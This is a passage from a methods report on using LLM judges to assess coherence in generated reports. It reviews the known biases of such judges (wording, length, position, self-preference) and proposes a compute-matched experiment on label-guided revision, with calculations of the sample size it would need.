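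Judgments of coherence also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *JudgeSense* (2026), Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. When the judges rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, rewording the question lowered a judge's agreement with itself by 18 percentage points more than repeating it did. The next largest drop, for factual accuracy, was about 6 points. The five-point scale doesn't fully explain the difference, since coherence still came out worst when the researchers reduced the scale to two values.

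Part of the trouble may be that judges receive a very broad definition of coherence. The coherence prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) combines logical flow, structure, consistency of argument, organisation and readability in one score. A revision could raise that score just by making the sentences easier to read.

### Whether judges notice misplaced text

No recent study seems to have tested whether judges detect shuffled paragraphs in full-length reports. *LongEval* (2025) ran a fairly similar test, replacing a growing share of the sections in machine-written papers with sections from other texts. The score for following the planned content fell from 88 to 52 percent, so the judge detected the foreign material. A misplaced section is harder to detect because all of its content belongs to the report.

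*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) also suggests that judges have trouble with order. It planted errors in good answers and found that three leading models of the time caught most breaks in coherence but missed most errors in the order of events.

Models may detect an inconsistency without reporting it. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), every model tested gave a lower probability to a story event that contradicted what came before than to one that fitted. But models assign these probabilities as they predict text, and a model used as a judge can still miss the contradiction in its written verdict.

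Researchers could test a judge on reports from their own study before using it. They would take sound reports and make one damaging change to each, such as moving a definition after the paragraph that needs it. The words and length stay the same, so a judge can't pass by preferring longer text. A paraphrase of each report would serve as a harmless control. Random shuffles would be less useful because some paragraphs can change places without harm.

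### Length, position and familiar writing

Revision often makes a text longer, and many judges favour longer texts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called two responses equal but the judge chose one, it chose the longer one 69 percent of the time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares medical answers, doubling the length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking. But longer answers may also be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two explanations by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Its Claude judge tended to mark down padded answers and preferred complete answers to truncated ones 96 percent of the time. Length bias therefore varies by judge, and a fair comparison should give every version of a report the same target length.

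The order in which a model judge sees two texts also affects its choice. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on 11 percent of pairs and GPT-5.2 on 46 percent. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the choices differ, but this also discards any real preference the judge had.

Judges may also favour writing by their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models judge one another. After correcting for answer quality, they found that each family gave its own answers 3 to 8 points more support than the other judges did, with an average of 6.7. By comparison, a study trying to detect a 55 percent preference is looking for a difference of only 5 points from an even split.

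Some apparent self-preference has other causes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions the judge had answered badly and compared its support for its own answer with its support for an equally bad answer from another model. Only about half of the earlier evidence for self-preference remained statistically significant, which suggests that judges are often just unsure on questions they find hard.

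If one model writes every version of a report, a judge's bias towards that model's family shouldn't by itself favour any version. But Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could easily predict, and repeated revision may move a text closer to the model's usual style. A judge from the same family could then prefer the revised version because it is more familiar. Using a judge from another family reduces this risk.

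### Removing the tags

A program should delete every intent tag, rationale and revision note before anyone compares the reports. Otherwise readers can tell which method produced which report, and the tags also help them navigate the text. Readers in Zhao and colleagues' user study gave higher ratings when they could see the intents, even though a visible label doesn't improve the paragraph below it.

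An LLM judge could have the same problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges. A tag that labels a passage as a comparison of two costs looks like good organisation and may convince the judge that the passage makes that comparison, even if it doesn't. Tags also make the text longer.

A program can find most of the tags by their markers, but someone should check for malformed ones. Every report should then get the same formatting. To find out how much the tags matter, researchers could show judges the same report with and without them.

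### A proposed comparison

Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below. One model writes reports on the same questions from the same sources under eight conditions, or arms. The arms are compute-matched, meaning the model may generate the same total amount of text in each, including tags, labels, criticism and rejected drafts. In an arm with only one draft, the model may use the rest of that allowance to reason before writing.

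| Arm | What the model does |
|---|---|
| One draft | Writes an ordinary report |
| Intents before writing | States each paragraph's purpose, then writes it |
| Best of several drafts | Writes several reports with stated intents and picks the best |
| Plain self-refinement | Criticises and revises a draft without labels |
| Labels, then revision | Labels each paragraph, justifies the label, compares it with the plan and revises |
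| Labels without rationales | Does the same with labels alone |
| Wrong labels | Revises using labels and rationales that don't fit the paragraphs |
| Outside labels | Revises using labels and rationales from a person or another model |

For each question, the five revising arms start from the same draft, which the model writes with stated intents. A program then removes the tags from the draft and saves them as the plan for the labelled arms. Every drafting prompt describes what each type of paragraph should contain, which avoids the kind of unfair comparison that Kamoi and colleagues criticised.

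The main comparison is between revision after labelling and plain self-refinement. If readers prefer the labelled version, the labels, the plan or both made the criticism more useful. A follow-up that gives the plan to plain self-refinement as well would show how much each contributed.

Comparing a draft written from stated intents with one ordinary draft shows the effect of planning alone. The full loop can then be compared with the planned draft to see whether revision adds anything. The loop should also beat the best of several ordinary drafts, because a user with the same budget could generate more reports and choose one. The writing model must choose the best draft itself, since letting the final judge choose would give this baseline an unfair advantage.

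Removing the rationales tests whether a short label is enough. If it is, the loop can generate much less text and use the saved budget for another round.

Giving the model wrong labels is the most informative control. If wrong labels help as much as correct ones, the benefit comes from rereading the draft or generating more text, not from the information about what each paragraph is for. If they lead to worse results than plain self-refinement, the model is acting on the labels, and its own labelling mistakes could make a text worse. The model might also detect that the labels are wrong and ignore them, so researchers should record how often this happens.

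If outside labels do much better than the model's own, labelling is a weak point of the loop. If they do no better, the problem is probably in the criticism or the revision. Text that another model generates to produce labels must count towards the budget. A person's labelling can't be measured in text in the same way, so that version is best treated as a test of how much the loop could improve with better labels.

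Readers would see two cleaned reports in random order and choose the one whose parts connect better and build toward an answer. They should also be able to choose neither, as in the human comparisons in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021). Some readers could mark where they can no longer follow the text, similar to how annotators for *CoheSentia* (2023) labelled coherence sentence by sentence. Those marks would show whether the loop repairs problems between paragraphs or only within them. Citations and coverage also need separate scores, because a revision can improve the organisation while losing the evidence.

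### How many judgements the comparison needs

If two versions are equally good, readers should prefer each about half the time. Suppose the true preference for one of them is p. The number of independent judgements needed to detect it, with an 80 percent chance of success and a 5 percent significance level, is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]².

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real preference. Detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 780 paired judgements, and detecting a 60 percent preference takes about 195. Halving the difference from an even split quadruples the number of judgements needed. Answers of "neither" don't count towards these totals.

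Existing benchmarks are small by this standard. With one judgement per question, the 100 test questions in SQA-CS-V2 are only enough to reliably detect a preference of at least about 64 percent. For the 63 papers in DeepScholar Bench, the minimum is about 67 percent.

Asking more people about each pair has limited benefit because their judgements are not independent. If one report in a pair is obviously muddled, most readers will choose the other. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per pair and ρ is the correlation between them. With five readers per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 1,400 judgements, spread over 280 pairs. The analysis should treat the question, not the individual judgement, as the unit.

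Related judge models have the same problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

An unreliable judge also makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people's preferences in 71 percent of comparisons and its mistakes are random. If people prefer one version 60 percent of the time, the judge will prefer it 0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.40, or about 54 percent, of the time. Detecting that smaller preference takes more than 1,000 judgements instead of 195. More judgements can compensate for random mistakes, but they can't correct a bias towards longer or more familiar text.

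Testing more contrasts raises the chance of a false positive. Seven independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one, so the researchers should name the main contrast before they see any results.

If comparing two reports takes a person 25 minutes, 780 judgements take 325 hours. A practical compromise would be to use an LLM judge for all the arms, provided it can detect misplaced paragraphs, and to have people read only the reports in the main contrast.
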